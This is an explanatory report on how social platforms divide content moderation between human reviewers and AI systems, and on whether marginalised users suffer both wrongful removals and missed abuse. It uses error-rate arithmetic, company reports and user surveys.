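# Dividing content moderation between human moderators and AI, and what it means for marginalised users

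## Who moderates a social platform, and what counts as a mistake?

Content moderation is the work of checking what people post online against a platform's rules and acting on whatever breaks them. This definition closely follows the wording of *What Is Content Moderation?*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Deleting a post is the best-known outcome, but the European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, also covers making a post harder to find, stopping it from earning money and closing its author's account.

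Large platforms receive more content than any team of people could review. YouTube receives hundreds of hours of video every minute, and gives this as its reason for automating part of the work. Software therefore does much of the sorting, and people take the harder cases. Both make mistakes, removing posts that the rules allow and leaving up posts that the rules forbid. People with little social power, for instance because of their race, sexuality, religion or disability, can be affected by both kinds of mistake, losing legitimate posts while abuse against them stays online.

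### From upload to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a gay man films a Pride march and captions the clip with a slur that he and his friends use for each other. This is a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense, and the platform's rules allow this use.

Some services show users a pre-publication warning that their draft may break a rule or hurt someone, and give them a chance to edit it. What happens if they post it unchanged varies, but TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* is a useful guide. Software first checks each upload's keywords, images, title, description and sound. If it finds no violation, the video goes live. If it finds a violation with high confidence, it removes the video without human review, which TikTok reserves for clear-cut matters such as nudity. It escalates doubtful videos to a person.

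"Confidence" here means a numerical score. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model makes a prediction about a post, for example that it is hate speech. A separate program then determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or pass it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Such systems usually act when the score is above a threshold. The company sets that threshold, so it can remove many more posts, or many fewer, without changing the model.

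Some automated removal doesn't require software to guess what a post means. The software compares each upload with a library of banned items, using digital fingerprints that survive small changes (perceptual hashing). *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a survey of moderation practice on fourteen platforms, describes a shared database of this sort that grew out of an effort by Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft against terrorist material. Near-copies are harder for software to classify. Meta gives the example of a misleading image about public health. A screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top is just as misleading, but a version with two words changed is true. People see the difference at once, but software that matches too loosely also deletes the true version, and software that matches too strictly lets the screenshot through.

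If the Pride clip gets a low score and goes live, it can still come back under review. TikTok may send a video to a moderator because many people have watched it, and any viewer can report it. Singhal and colleagues note that a platform might delete a post once enough users have flagged it, or might have moderators look at it. Either way, the outcome depends partly on who is watching. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, repeats a point from earlier research that people flag what offends their own norms, which may be sexist or homophobic. Some of the reports against the clip may come from viewers who object to Pride itself.

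Human moderators do not read every user report. Meta uses software to settle a report whenever the software can analyse the post. Meta ranks the remaining reports by how much harm the post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, and the company concluded that they spent too much of it on trivial or harmless posts.

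Meta's *How review teams work* describes a system that sends difficult posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass a case up to specialists. It also explains, using racial slurs as its example, that the same word can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another, which is the problem the Pride clip raises. In some cases Meta therefore gives reviewers extra background on the word.

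If the decision goes against the clip, removal is one of several possible outcomes. Meta groups its measures under "remove, reduce and inform", meaning it can take a post down, show it to fewer people, or add context to it. Singhal and colleagues call removal hard moderation and count labels and reduced reach as soft moderation. Reddit, a site made up of user-run communities called subreddits, can also quarantine a whole community, so that visitors must click through a warning page to enter. Penalties also build up on accounts. In Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a filing under a Californian law, the penalties for some violations rise from a warning through suspensions of three and seven days to a permanent ban. Under such a system, a wrongful removal that nobody corrects makes the next penalty harsher.

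The man's remaining option is to appeal, which means asking the platform to look at the decision again. TikTok gives him the reason for the removal and passes his appeal to a moderator, and YouTube promises that a person will review every appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out the company's gradual move to AI review. Under this plan, users keep the right to appeal, and people will still decide appeals against disabled accounts. Singhal and colleagues read the European Union's data-protection regulation as guaranteeing human review when someone challenges a purely automated decision.

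### The people and programs that judge

The crudest form of automated moderation is a word filter. Reddit's Automod works largely this way, flagging or removing comments that contain listed words, phrases or patterns.

A classifier is a model that scores posts for breaking a rule. Staff collect thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe, and the model learns what separates the two. The training doesn't include the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so the classifier applies the rule only as well as the examples represent it. When the rule changes, the platform has to retrain the classifier, but it is fast and cheap enough to run on every post.

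An LLM moderator is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a written policy and a post together. It gives a verdict with its reasoning, and changing a rule can be as simple as rewriting a paragraph. However, it is slower than a classifier and uses more computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. OpenAI therefore combines the two, using small classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look and the larger model to judge it. Reddit is adding LLM moderators to individual subreddits. Android Authority (2026) reports on a tool that judges whether a post matches the "intent" of a subreddit's rule and lets the people who run the subreddit choose between flagging and automatic removal.

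Platforms and their contractors pay human reviewers to judge posts against the platform's rules. Some reviewers are platform employees, but many work for outside firms in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where they see the most complex and distressing material under precarious conditions (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, *Inside content moderation*). *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial moderation software, reports that pay can be as low as 1.80 dollars an hour. The guidelines and algorithms come mostly from Europe and North America, so reviewers may be applying rules from one continent to jokes from another without any particular connection to either place.

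Volunteer moderators are unpaid users who set and enforce the rules of one community, such as a subreddit or a channel on the live-streaming site Twitch. On Reddit, they typically come from the community's most active members and must also uphold sitewide rules, which take precedence over local ones. They know what is normal in their community, where an outsider may mistake ordinary remarks for abuse or miss abuse that looks ordinary.

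### Counting the mistakes

Over-moderation means acting against posts that the rules permit (false positives). Under-moderation means leaving up posts that the rules forbid (false negatives). Counting both errors takes a four-cell table. The figures here are invented and cover 10,000 posts, of which 200 break a rule.

| | Rules forbid the post | Rules permit the post |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform removes it** | 150 (true positives, TP) | 100 (false positives, FP) |
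| **Platform leaves it up** | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 9,700 (true negatives, TN) |

The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the platform removes:

$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{100}{9{,}800} \approx 1\%$$

Recall is the share of forbidden posts that it catches:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\%$$

The other 25 per cent is the false negative rate. Precision is the share of removals that were right:

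$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{150}{250} = 60\%$$

The same hundred wrong removals look negligible as a share of permitted posts (one in a hundred) and rather bad as a share of removals (two in five), because permitted posts vastly outnumber forbidden ones, as they do on any real platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows the same pattern in real figures. About one removal in ten was an error, but wrong removals made up less than one in a thousand of all the pieces of content that users produced.

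Precision is the easiest measure for platforms to check, since they have a list of everything they removed and can review a sample. Finding the posts they missed means searching the far larger number still online. A company can also improve its precision just by removing less. If it acts only on the most blatant posts, nearly all its removals will be right, but recall will fall.

### Why one group can suffer both

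These totals don't show whose posts were moderated wrongly. That requires separate error rates for each group, and the groups that matter most here are marginalised ones. Haimson and colleagues use the term for people whom society excludes or treats as peripheral, particularly those who face systemic oppression because of their gender, race or another part of their identity. EIGE, the European Union's agency for gender equality, has a longer list of grounds that includes religion, disability, sexual orientation, income and where someone lives. It defines membership relative to a particular culture and history, so a faith can be marginalised in one country and dominant in a neighbouring one. It also includes the risk to people who are only perceived as members of a marginalised group.

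Having many posts removed does not by itself make a group marginalised in this sense. Some political conservatives see themselves as marginalised on social media. Haimson and colleagues acknowledge this but take a "social justice perspective" and reserve the term for oppressed groups. Readers may reject that value choice, but error rates are calculated the same way for any group.

A platform can be too strict and too lax with the same group, because over-moderation mostly affects what the group's members write and under-moderation mostly affects what other people write about them. If 500 of the permitted posts in the invented set of 10,000 come from members of one small minority, and the platform removes 40 of these, their false positive rate is 8 per cent, against about 0.6 per cent for everyone else. If 40 of the 200 forbidden posts are attacks on this minority, and the platform catches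 only 10, recall is 25 per cent for those attacks and 87.5 per cent for the other forbidden posts. None of the figures in the table above would change.

A system easily gets into this position if it reacts to vocabulary. The Pride caption scores high because it contains a slur. Hartmann and colleagues quote a sentence, taken from a research dataset, that links a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. The sentence is plainly racist, but it contains no slur and names no race, and software often misses this kind of abuse. If the platform lowers the threshold far enough to catch it, the system may first remove several more of the gay man's clips.

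User reports can have the same effect. Hostile viewers can send a group's permitted posts to review by reporting them. When a member of the group reports an insult, the report enters a queue that prioritises fast-spreading posts, and an insult to one person may not spread at all.

### When the right answer is in dispute

These calculations assume that someone knows which posts the rules forbid. That is reasonable for some material, such as child sexual abuse images, which the law requires platforms to remove and few people would argue about. But hate speech and misinformation have no universally accepted definitions, and Singhal and colleagues found no consensus among platforms on what to moderate.

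Applying even a clear rule may require facts that the post does not contain. Whether a remark is bullying often depends on the relationship between two people, which is why Meta considers bullying a matter for reviewers with the right expertise. Stenzel and colleagues give the example of the "OK" hand emoji, which signals approval in the United States but is offensive in Brazil. Sarcasm and in-group jokes depend on what the author meant, which a reviewer can usually only guess.

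Moderators of the same community, applying the same rules, also disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit comment that a word filter removed, a volunteer moderator restored, and another volunteer removed again. In the logs of 24 subreddits, about one case in seven involved a conflict of this kind. These communities had chosen to publish their logs and many of them discuss politics, so such conflicts may well be less common in calmer communities. Frequent causes included trolling and brigading, where a crowd from elsewhere arrives to disrupt a discussion. As a benchmark, the study treats the last action on a comment as the correct one. This is workable, but the last moderator to act may not be the one who best understands the comment.

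Barnoy (2026) argues in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* that users, AI systems and paid moderators apply different thresholds, and that no one should treat paid moderators as a neutral gold standard, because their decisions also reflect their employer's concern with compliance and risk. Two people who agree on what a post means can still disagree about whether to remove it, because one considers a wrongful removal worse than a missed insult.

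When a platform audits its removals, someone has to label the Pride clip as permitted or forbidden. A labeller who does not know that gay men use the word among themselves will probably mark the clip as hate speech. The removal then counts as a true positive, which raises the platform's measured precision.

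## What does a platform gain and lose when AI replaces human reviewers?

If a reviewer mistakes the Pride clip for hate speech and the platform trains an AI system on that decision, the system may learn the same mistake. Meta's LLM moderators learned partly from past rulings by human reviewers, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Those LLMs are now taking over much of the reviewers' work.

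### The shift at Meta and TikTok

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside firms to enforce its rules and more on "more advanced AI systems". Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms. Meta says a new system takes over only after it has consistently done better than the existing methods. People will still decide appeals against disabled accounts and when to report a user to the police.

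By June, according to the Financial Times, LLMs had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and Meta wanted the share to pass 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which also summarises the report, dates the first half of this change to 2025, before the public announcement. The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, which would help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta disputed that motive and said it aimed to improve quality.

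The Guardian reported in November that Meta employees were worried about the results. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a passage about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees also told the Guardian that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users had more trouble getting a wrong decision corrected.

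TikTok also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026 it cut its trust and safety staff, who enforce its rules, for the second year running, with job losses in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). Its Dublin office was to lose about 300 people overall, even after the company created 320 new posts (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). Within weeks, TikTok told Dublin staff about a further round of lay-offs (The Irish Times, *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs*, 2026).

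AI did not take all of these jobs. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the two companies were also moving part of the work elsewhere. TikTok described the Dublin plan as a reorganisation that would let its teams grow and adapt more easily.

Some of the dismissed London workers are contesting the cuts. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years and argues that people like her protect the public from what the software misses. TikTok replies that automation already does nearly all the work, and that over 97 per cent of the more than 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026 were removed automatically. This doesn't quite answer her, because the remainder could still be more than five million videos in three months, and a share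 of removals does not show how many harmful videos stayed up.

### What was left to automate

Before the latest shift, Facebook still relied on people for some kinds of removal in the European Union. Software accounted for 19.3 million of the 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content that Facebook removed there in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Its share varied by rule, from 99 per cent of removals for spam and 94 per cent for nudity and sexual activity to 49 per cent for hateful conduct, 15 per cent for bullying and harassment, and 11 per cent for violence and incitement.

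People therefore made most of the removals under the rules that matter most to marginalised users. These rules protect them from abuse, but a platform that misreads the Pride clip will probably delete it under one of the same rules. Replacing reviewers here affects these users more than the overall volume suggests. X has relied on people even more heavily for hate speech, using automation alone for 0.25 per cent of more than two million such removals, according to its 2024 transparency report.

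AI could make moderation considerably faster. Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on European users' notices of illegal content, all of which went to human reviewers. The notices presumably spent most of that time in a queue, since a person can judge a short comment in seconds. An LLM can work through many posts at once, so a platform could examine reports that now sit at the bottom of the queue, such as an insult that only one person has seen. For someone facing daily low-level abuse, this might be the largest benefit of automation.

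Meta also has some evidence that the new systems find more violating content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

The dispute about cost affects how far to trust the rollout, because a company that stands to save billions has a reason to declare its AI good enough early. Staff told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure performance, which Meta denies.

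### More languages, but how much understanding?

Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It can also add capacity in any of them as needed, which is difficult with human reviewers. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), from the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, counts reviewers using the platforms' own reports for late 2025. It gives 2,961 Spanish-speaking reviewers for Facebook and Instagram together, but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. TikTok had 11 Danish-speaking moderators, down from 27 in 2023. In a small language, the realistic alternative to an LLM may therefore be one overworked reviewer or none at all.

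Processing a language is easier than understanding the people who use it, though. Meta says its systems can adapt to niche subcultures, regional code words and slang, which the Pride clip requires, but the results it published in March don't measure this. Meta reported that the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, reduced user reports of impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent, and caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. The one example it gives of picking up nuance is a fake sporting-goods shop with a real logo and suspiciously low prices.

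Software is well suited to detecting scams. In another of Meta's examples, someone suddenly logged in to an account from a new place, changed its password and edited its profile. Each change looks harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggest theft, and all the evidence is in the account's records. Recognising a reclaimed slur often requires information from outside the post, such as who the speaker is and how their friends talk. Good results on scams are therefore weak evidence of how well software moderates hate speech, and researchers have audited LLM moderators separately on hate speech.

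A model trained on reviewers' past decisions depends on people to notice when slang changes, such as when a harmless word becomes an insult. A platform with fewer reviewers in a community's language gets fewer new decisions to train on, and its model may keep applying a word's old meaning.

The campaign group APC argues in its critique *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that Meta's cuts will hurt most where people already face political insecurity and neglect. It also concedes that the human system in those places was chronically understaffed, enforced rules inconsistently and handled appeals slowly.

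### What the 13 per cent hides

Meta responded to the Guardian's story with a general denial, saying that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on politics or advocacy are baseless. It said it had long used AI for enforcement and had begun experimenting this year with more advanced systems. According to Meta, in the latest tests these systems made on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against forbidden content and found 10 per cent more actual violations. Users who disagree with a decision can appeal.

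In the invented set of 10,000 posts, Meta's reported gains would cut wrong removals from 100 to about 87 and raise correct removals from 150 to 165, out of 200 forbidden posts. Precision would rise from 60 to 65 per cent and recall from 75 to 82.5 per cent. These figures assume that "mistakes" means wrong removals, though Meta does not specify this. If the gains are real, the system wrongly removes fewer posts and also catches more forbidden ones, which changing the threshold alone cannot normally achieve.

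The statement leaves out which rules and languages the tests covered, how many posts they used and who decided what counted as a mistake. Elsewhere Meta says it compares its AI systems with its most experienced reviewers. Their judgement is probably better than average, but if they too misread the Pride clip, its removal by an AI system counts as correct.

Even a perfectly accurate average can conceal a worse outcome for some users. In this invented test, human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 on posts by a majority and 100 on posts by a minority:

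| Mistakes on posts by | Human reviewers | AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 690 | −23% |
| Minority | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| **Everyone** | **1,000** | **870** | **−13%** |

The total falls by 13 per cent because each group counts in proportion to its share of the original mistakes:

$$0.9 \times (-23.3\%) + 0.1 \times (+80\%) \approx -13\%$$

If human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 100 of them on posts by a minority that writes a tenth of all posts, they misjudge both groups at the same rate. An AI that cuts the total by 13 per cent, to 870, could still misjudge the minority's posts more than twice as often as the majority's. The same total could also come from 830 mistakes on the majority's posts and 40 on the minority's, a fall of 60 per cent for the minority. Nobody can tell from the 13 per cent alone which of these is closer to the truth.

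Meta publishes some accuracy figures by language, but none by social group. Its European report includes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. For ordinary Facebook content in the first half of 2025, this was 5.9 per cent in Slovenian, 10.7 per cent in English, 20.6 per cent in Spanish and 24.7 per cent in Maltese. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1 per cent, lower than the rate for any single language, presumably because it also includes other kinds of automated action.

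These rates are a rough guide at best. Meta warns that some reversals do not correct an error and that some errors never lead to a reversal. Irish had a rate of only 6.3 per cent and no dedicated reviewers, while Spanish had the most reviewers of any EU language and one of the highest rates. A low rate might mean that the software was accurate, or that few users appealed and nobody noticed the mistakes. The figures also don't include a comparable rate for human decisions, so they can't show whether replacing people helped.

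The broader measure of precision is less detailed, as Meta gives only one figure for each platform, about 91 per cent for Facebook and 92 per cent for Instagram in the first half of 2026. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label samples of removed posts in several languages. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles disagreements. A breakdown by language therefore looks feasible, at least for the larger languages. A breakdown by group is harder, because Meta would have to know which users are gay or disabled, and many of them would not want it to know. It could instead test its systems on posts that volunteers from each group contribute. Meta says it checks systems for fairness before they go live, but gives no results.

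### Consistency and accountability

Human reviewers can differ widely in what they remove. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave twenty people the same definition of hate speech and the same hundred comments, half of them hateful. One person deleted 5 per cent of the hateful comments and another deleted 98 per cent. Most participants had no experience as moderators, and trained reviewers would probably agree more, but on a platform with thousands of reviewers, the decision on a post still depends partly on who reviews it. With AI, the platform can apply much the same judgement to every post.

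When one model judges every post, it also repeats its mistakes across the platform. If one reviewer in three misreads the Pride clip, most of the clips from the filmmaker and his friends will stay up, and a second reviewer may well reverse a wrong decision, whereas if the model misreads it, every such clip may be removed. Technical faults spread just as fast. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

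Replacing human reviewers can remove people who could tell the public how a platform moderates. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* points out that Meta's contractors can serve as a check on the company because they see what it removes and what it leaves up. Ouazar could describe TikTok's moderation work to a journalist because she had done it. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some Meta employees suggested to the Guardian that opaque AI systems could make contentious decisions harder to see.

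The same article reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The increase is a weak warning sign, because a monitoring group's total also rises when more people know where to report a takedown, and the count does not separate AI decisions from human ones.

Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much forbidden content remains online. If the measuring system has the same blind spots as the moderating system, a coded insult that both miss will count as permitted speech, and the published figures will improve. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, calls for regular audits based on actual performance, and for independent oversight whether people or machines do the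 moderating. Appeals give users some protection, and European law limits how far a platform can automate them, but an appeal helps only the person who makes it.

### What the work does to reviewers

The strongest argument for automation may be the harm the work does to human reviewers. Ouazar lists child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism, self-harm and animal abuse among the content she saw at TikTok. Park and colleagues cite earlier studies that link this work to distress, anxiety, burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder, and another on how the strain can drive moderators to quit. Their summary gives no rates, so it shows a serious risk but not how many reviewers fall ill.

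Pay is often poor as well. Hartmann and colleagues reported wages as low as 1.80 dollars an hour, and Harrison Dupré notes that critics have called Sama, Meta's long-time moderation contractor in Africa, a "sweatshop" for how it treated its minimally paid staff.

A platform can instead keep its reviewers and make the material less painful. Park and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which blurring images or removing their colour improved how moderators felt without making them less accurate. Text is harder to soften because the harm is in the meaning. With HateBuffer, they try to do something similar for hate speech. It covers the name of the targeted group with a grey box and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones written by an LLM. In one comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", it changed that word to "embarrassing moment". Moderators can click to see the original.

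The researchers asked 80 people, with an average age of 24, to moderate 100 Korean news comments for a fictional website. Eleven had moderated online before. The participants, in four groups of 20, filled in questionnaires about mood and fatigue before and after moderating. Mood scores range from −24 to 24, where higher is better, and fatigue scores range from −28 to 54, where higher is worse.

| What the group saw | Mood, before → after | Fatigue, before → after | Recall | Minutes |
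|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 9.1 | 62% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 10.7 → 2.7 | 2.3 → 6.2 | 54% | 18 |
| Phrases softened | 10.4 → 0.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 | 67% | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.4 → −0.3 | 3.8 → 10.5 | 71% | 25 |

Mood fell sharply and fatigue rose in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly afterwards. HateBuffer made the comments seem less hateful. People who saw the originals rated the hateful ones 3.94 out of 5 for severity, against 3.56 to 3.66 in the other groups. Three-quarters of those who saw softened phrases said this had protected their well-being, but the mood scores do not support this.

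Accuracy stayed between 75 and 80 per cent throughout, and the apparent gain in recall is small enough to be due to chance. The effect on time was clearer. People who saw softened phrases took about 40 per cent longer, so a platform would need more reviewers for the same number of posts, or each reviewer would be exposed for longer. The test lasted about an hour and used only text, so a benefit over months of work remains possible. No group read only harmless comments, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in mood came from the hate speech and how much from a tedious task.

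One interview participant said that hateful comments about her own gender would hurt and depress her more if she could see the target. This matters for reviewers from marginalised groups, because a platform that hires gay reviewers for their understanding of gay users' speech is also asking them to read a great deal of abuse about gay people.

The welfare argument for automation is stronger for some material than for others. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare people some of the worst images while losing comparatively little knowledge of language or culture. Hate speech is more difficult, because reading it is wearing and judging it often requires an understanding of context that Meta's own employees find lacking in the AI. If the software settles the easy cases and sends people only the rest, abuse may make up more of what the remaining reviewers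 see. Reviewers who lose their jobs no longer have to see the material, but they also lose their pay.

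## Are marginalised users moderated more and protected less?

Meta publishes no error rates by social group, so researchers who want to know how moderation treats transgender, Black or disabled people have mostly had to ask them. Their answers reflect the combined effect of the rules, the software, the reviewers and the other users who send in reports.

### Who loses posts and accounts

In 2021 Haimson and colleagues published an early attempt to measure the differences. They asked 909 American adults from a paid survey panel whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down their content or their account for reasons they disagreed with. They recruited extra transgender, LGBTQ, non-white and conservative people to compare these groups with others. Across the sample, 29 per cent said they had lost content and 12 per cent said they had lost an account.

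| Group (comparison group) | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender (cisgender) | 46% (26%) | 19% (10%) |
| Conservative (politically moderate) | 34% (25%) | 21% (10%) |
| Black (white) | no significant difference | 16% (10%) |

The gaps in the table remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, income, education and other traits. But gay, lesbian and bisexual respondents who were not transgender did not report significantly more removals than straight respondents, and Latino and Asian respondents did not report significantly more than white respondents.

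### Why similar rates can have different causes

A group may lose many posts because its members break the rules more often, or because the platform misjudges them more often. Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts and each lose 40. Group A wrote 40 forbidden posts, and the platform removed 32 of them along with 8 permitted posts. Group B wrote 10 forbidden posts, and the platform removed 8 of them along with 32 permitted posts. The removal rate is 4 per cent for both groups, but the false positive rate, the share of permitted posts removed, is 0.8 per cent for A and 3.2 per cent for B.

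Haimson and colleagues therefore ran a second survey, in which people described what the sites had removed. They analysed the answers of 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black, some in more than one group, and compared the descriptions with the sites' rules as far as they could. The table gives the share of each group that described each kind of removal.

| What the site removed | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
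|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false claims | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Content removed as adult that followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Conservatives more often described posts that did break the rules. Facebook banned one for 30 days for writing that he hated LGBT people, and he insisted that the post was true. Tumblr removed a transgender participant's selfie that showed their chest covered with tape, which the site's rules allowed. Another site classed a participant's pictures of cats as sexual and removed them. Facebook removed a post about the murder of George Floyd as hate speech.

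The result for conservatives fits a 2021 report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found no trustworthy large-scale study showing that platforms remove conservative content for ideological reasons. The evidence that platforms wrongly remove transgender and Black users' posts is suggestive, but thinner than the first survey's totals make it look. The researchers, who acknowledge that they are all politically liberal, never saw the posts. The largest group of apparent mistakes, permitted posts removed as adult content, came from 14 transgender people. Some removals were also arguable. One participant had posted "Men are trash" about their own sexual assault, which a reviewer could read as a victim's anger or as an attack on a gender.

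Calculating a real false positive rate also requires knowing how many permitted posts each group wrote, which a survey of removals can't show. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) came a little closer. Ungless, Markl and Ross asked 627 TikTok users in the United Kingdom which of 13 contentious topics, including politics, swearing and sex education, they had posted about, and then compared those who had posted on at least one. About 13 per cent of users reported a removal. Men reported more removals of offensive posts than women did, but they had also posted more of them, which explained the whole difference.

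Posting habits did not explain the removals reported by the 73 disabled respondents, since disabled users were significantly more likely to report removals even among people who had posted on these topics. This check is crude because two videos on the same topic can differ in whether they break a rule. Unlike in the American survey, the 20 transgender respondents did not report significantly more removals than others, but with so few people only a very large gap would have been statistically significant.

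Platforms may remove disabled users' content partly because they misread replies to abuse. *Understanding the Video Content Creation Journey of Creators with Sensory Impairment* (2025) cites earlier research warning that automated moderation may penalise disabled people for answering their harassers. A study of blind TikTok users, listed among the references of *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), takes its title from a user's complaint that TikTok had flagged them for "supposed bullying" after they replied to someone who had harassed them about their disability. The complaint shows that one user experienced this, but gives little indication of how common it is.

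### Losing an audience without notice

Users often call reduced reach shadowbanning. According to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), platforms usually impose it without telling the author or the viewers, and have often denied using it. The same paper describes an earlier study in which Facebook commenters became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed theirs and notified them. When Facebook only hid the comments, which many of the commenters may never have known, the researchers could detect no effect.

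In the TikTok survey, 14 per cent of respondents believed that the platform had suppressed their videos. Among Black respondents, 20 per cent reported suppression and 11 per cent reported removal, while among white respondents both figures were about 12 per cent. Disabled respondents again reported more suppression than others who had posted on the same list of topics. These beliefs may be mistaken, since the questionnaire gave very few views as an example of a sign of suppression, and a video can also get few views because few people like it.

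Users are sometimes right to suspect unequal treatment. Ungless and colleagues cite documents that the German news site Netzpolitik published in 2019, which showed that TikTok's human moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people.

Outsiders can detect some hidden restrictions. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) describes software that checked millions of Twitter accounts to test the company's explanation that a bug caused the restrictions. A random bug would affect users evenly, but the restricted accounts tended to be in groups that interacted with one another. This kind of check can identify restricted accounts, but it does not show why Twitter restricted them or whether their owners were marginalised.

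### When other users do the reporting

Users can lose their whole account because of repeated hostile reports. In 2023 Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University who has lost accounts herself, held workshops with 45 users from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa about account deletion and malicious reporting. She argues that the reporting tools let people silence users they disagree with, and that sex workers, LGBTQ people, people of colour, journalists and activists suffer most. Losing an account can cut someone off from paid work and friends.

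The workshops were meant to produce remedies and brought together people these practices had already harmed, so they show how serious the harm can be but not how often it happens. In Haimson and colleagues' second survey, only 3 of the 207 participants described a mass-reporting campaign. The true number may be higher, because targets often can't see who reported them.

*The Burden of Bearing Witness* (Kojah, Thach and colleagues, 2026) shows how little people may know about who reported their posts. It draws on interviews in 2018 with 13 Venezuelans living abroad, some of whom shared violent images from home because their American friends did not believe what was happening there. Facebook removed several posts by a student, Jose. He suspected someone in the Venezuelan government of reporting him, or possibly his mother, who was afraid for his safety. Another man guessed that relatives, who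 were among the people he was speaking up for, had reported his posts because they did not want to see the violence.

### Evidence mistaken for nudity

Kojah and colleagues also interviewed nine journalists, activists, politicians and lawyers from ethnic minorities in Nigeria, who use social media to document attacks on their communities. One of them, Reuben, photographed children in a camp for people who had fled such attacks. He says Facebook suspended him for nudity, probably because the children had few clothes. It also removed his joke that Nigerians are crazy as "racial profiling", although he is Nigerian.

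Alheri, a community organiser, received a nudity warning after posting a picture of an injured man in hospital wearing only boxer shorts. She now covers injuries with a smiley emoji, which protects her account but hides part of the evidence she is trying to preserve. Nine interviews can't show how often this happens in Nigeria, but they reveal a harm that a count of removals would miss, because Alheri's later posts stay online with the injuries covered.

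### The abuse that stays up

The same interviews also include a failure to remove abuse. Makut, a local politician, posted on X about the killing of a senator from an ethnic minority. Commenters replied in Hausa, which has about 88 million speakers in West Africa, that they were glad and that more should die. Makut says that X left the comments up. He wonders why, since X can translate Hausa for its readers.

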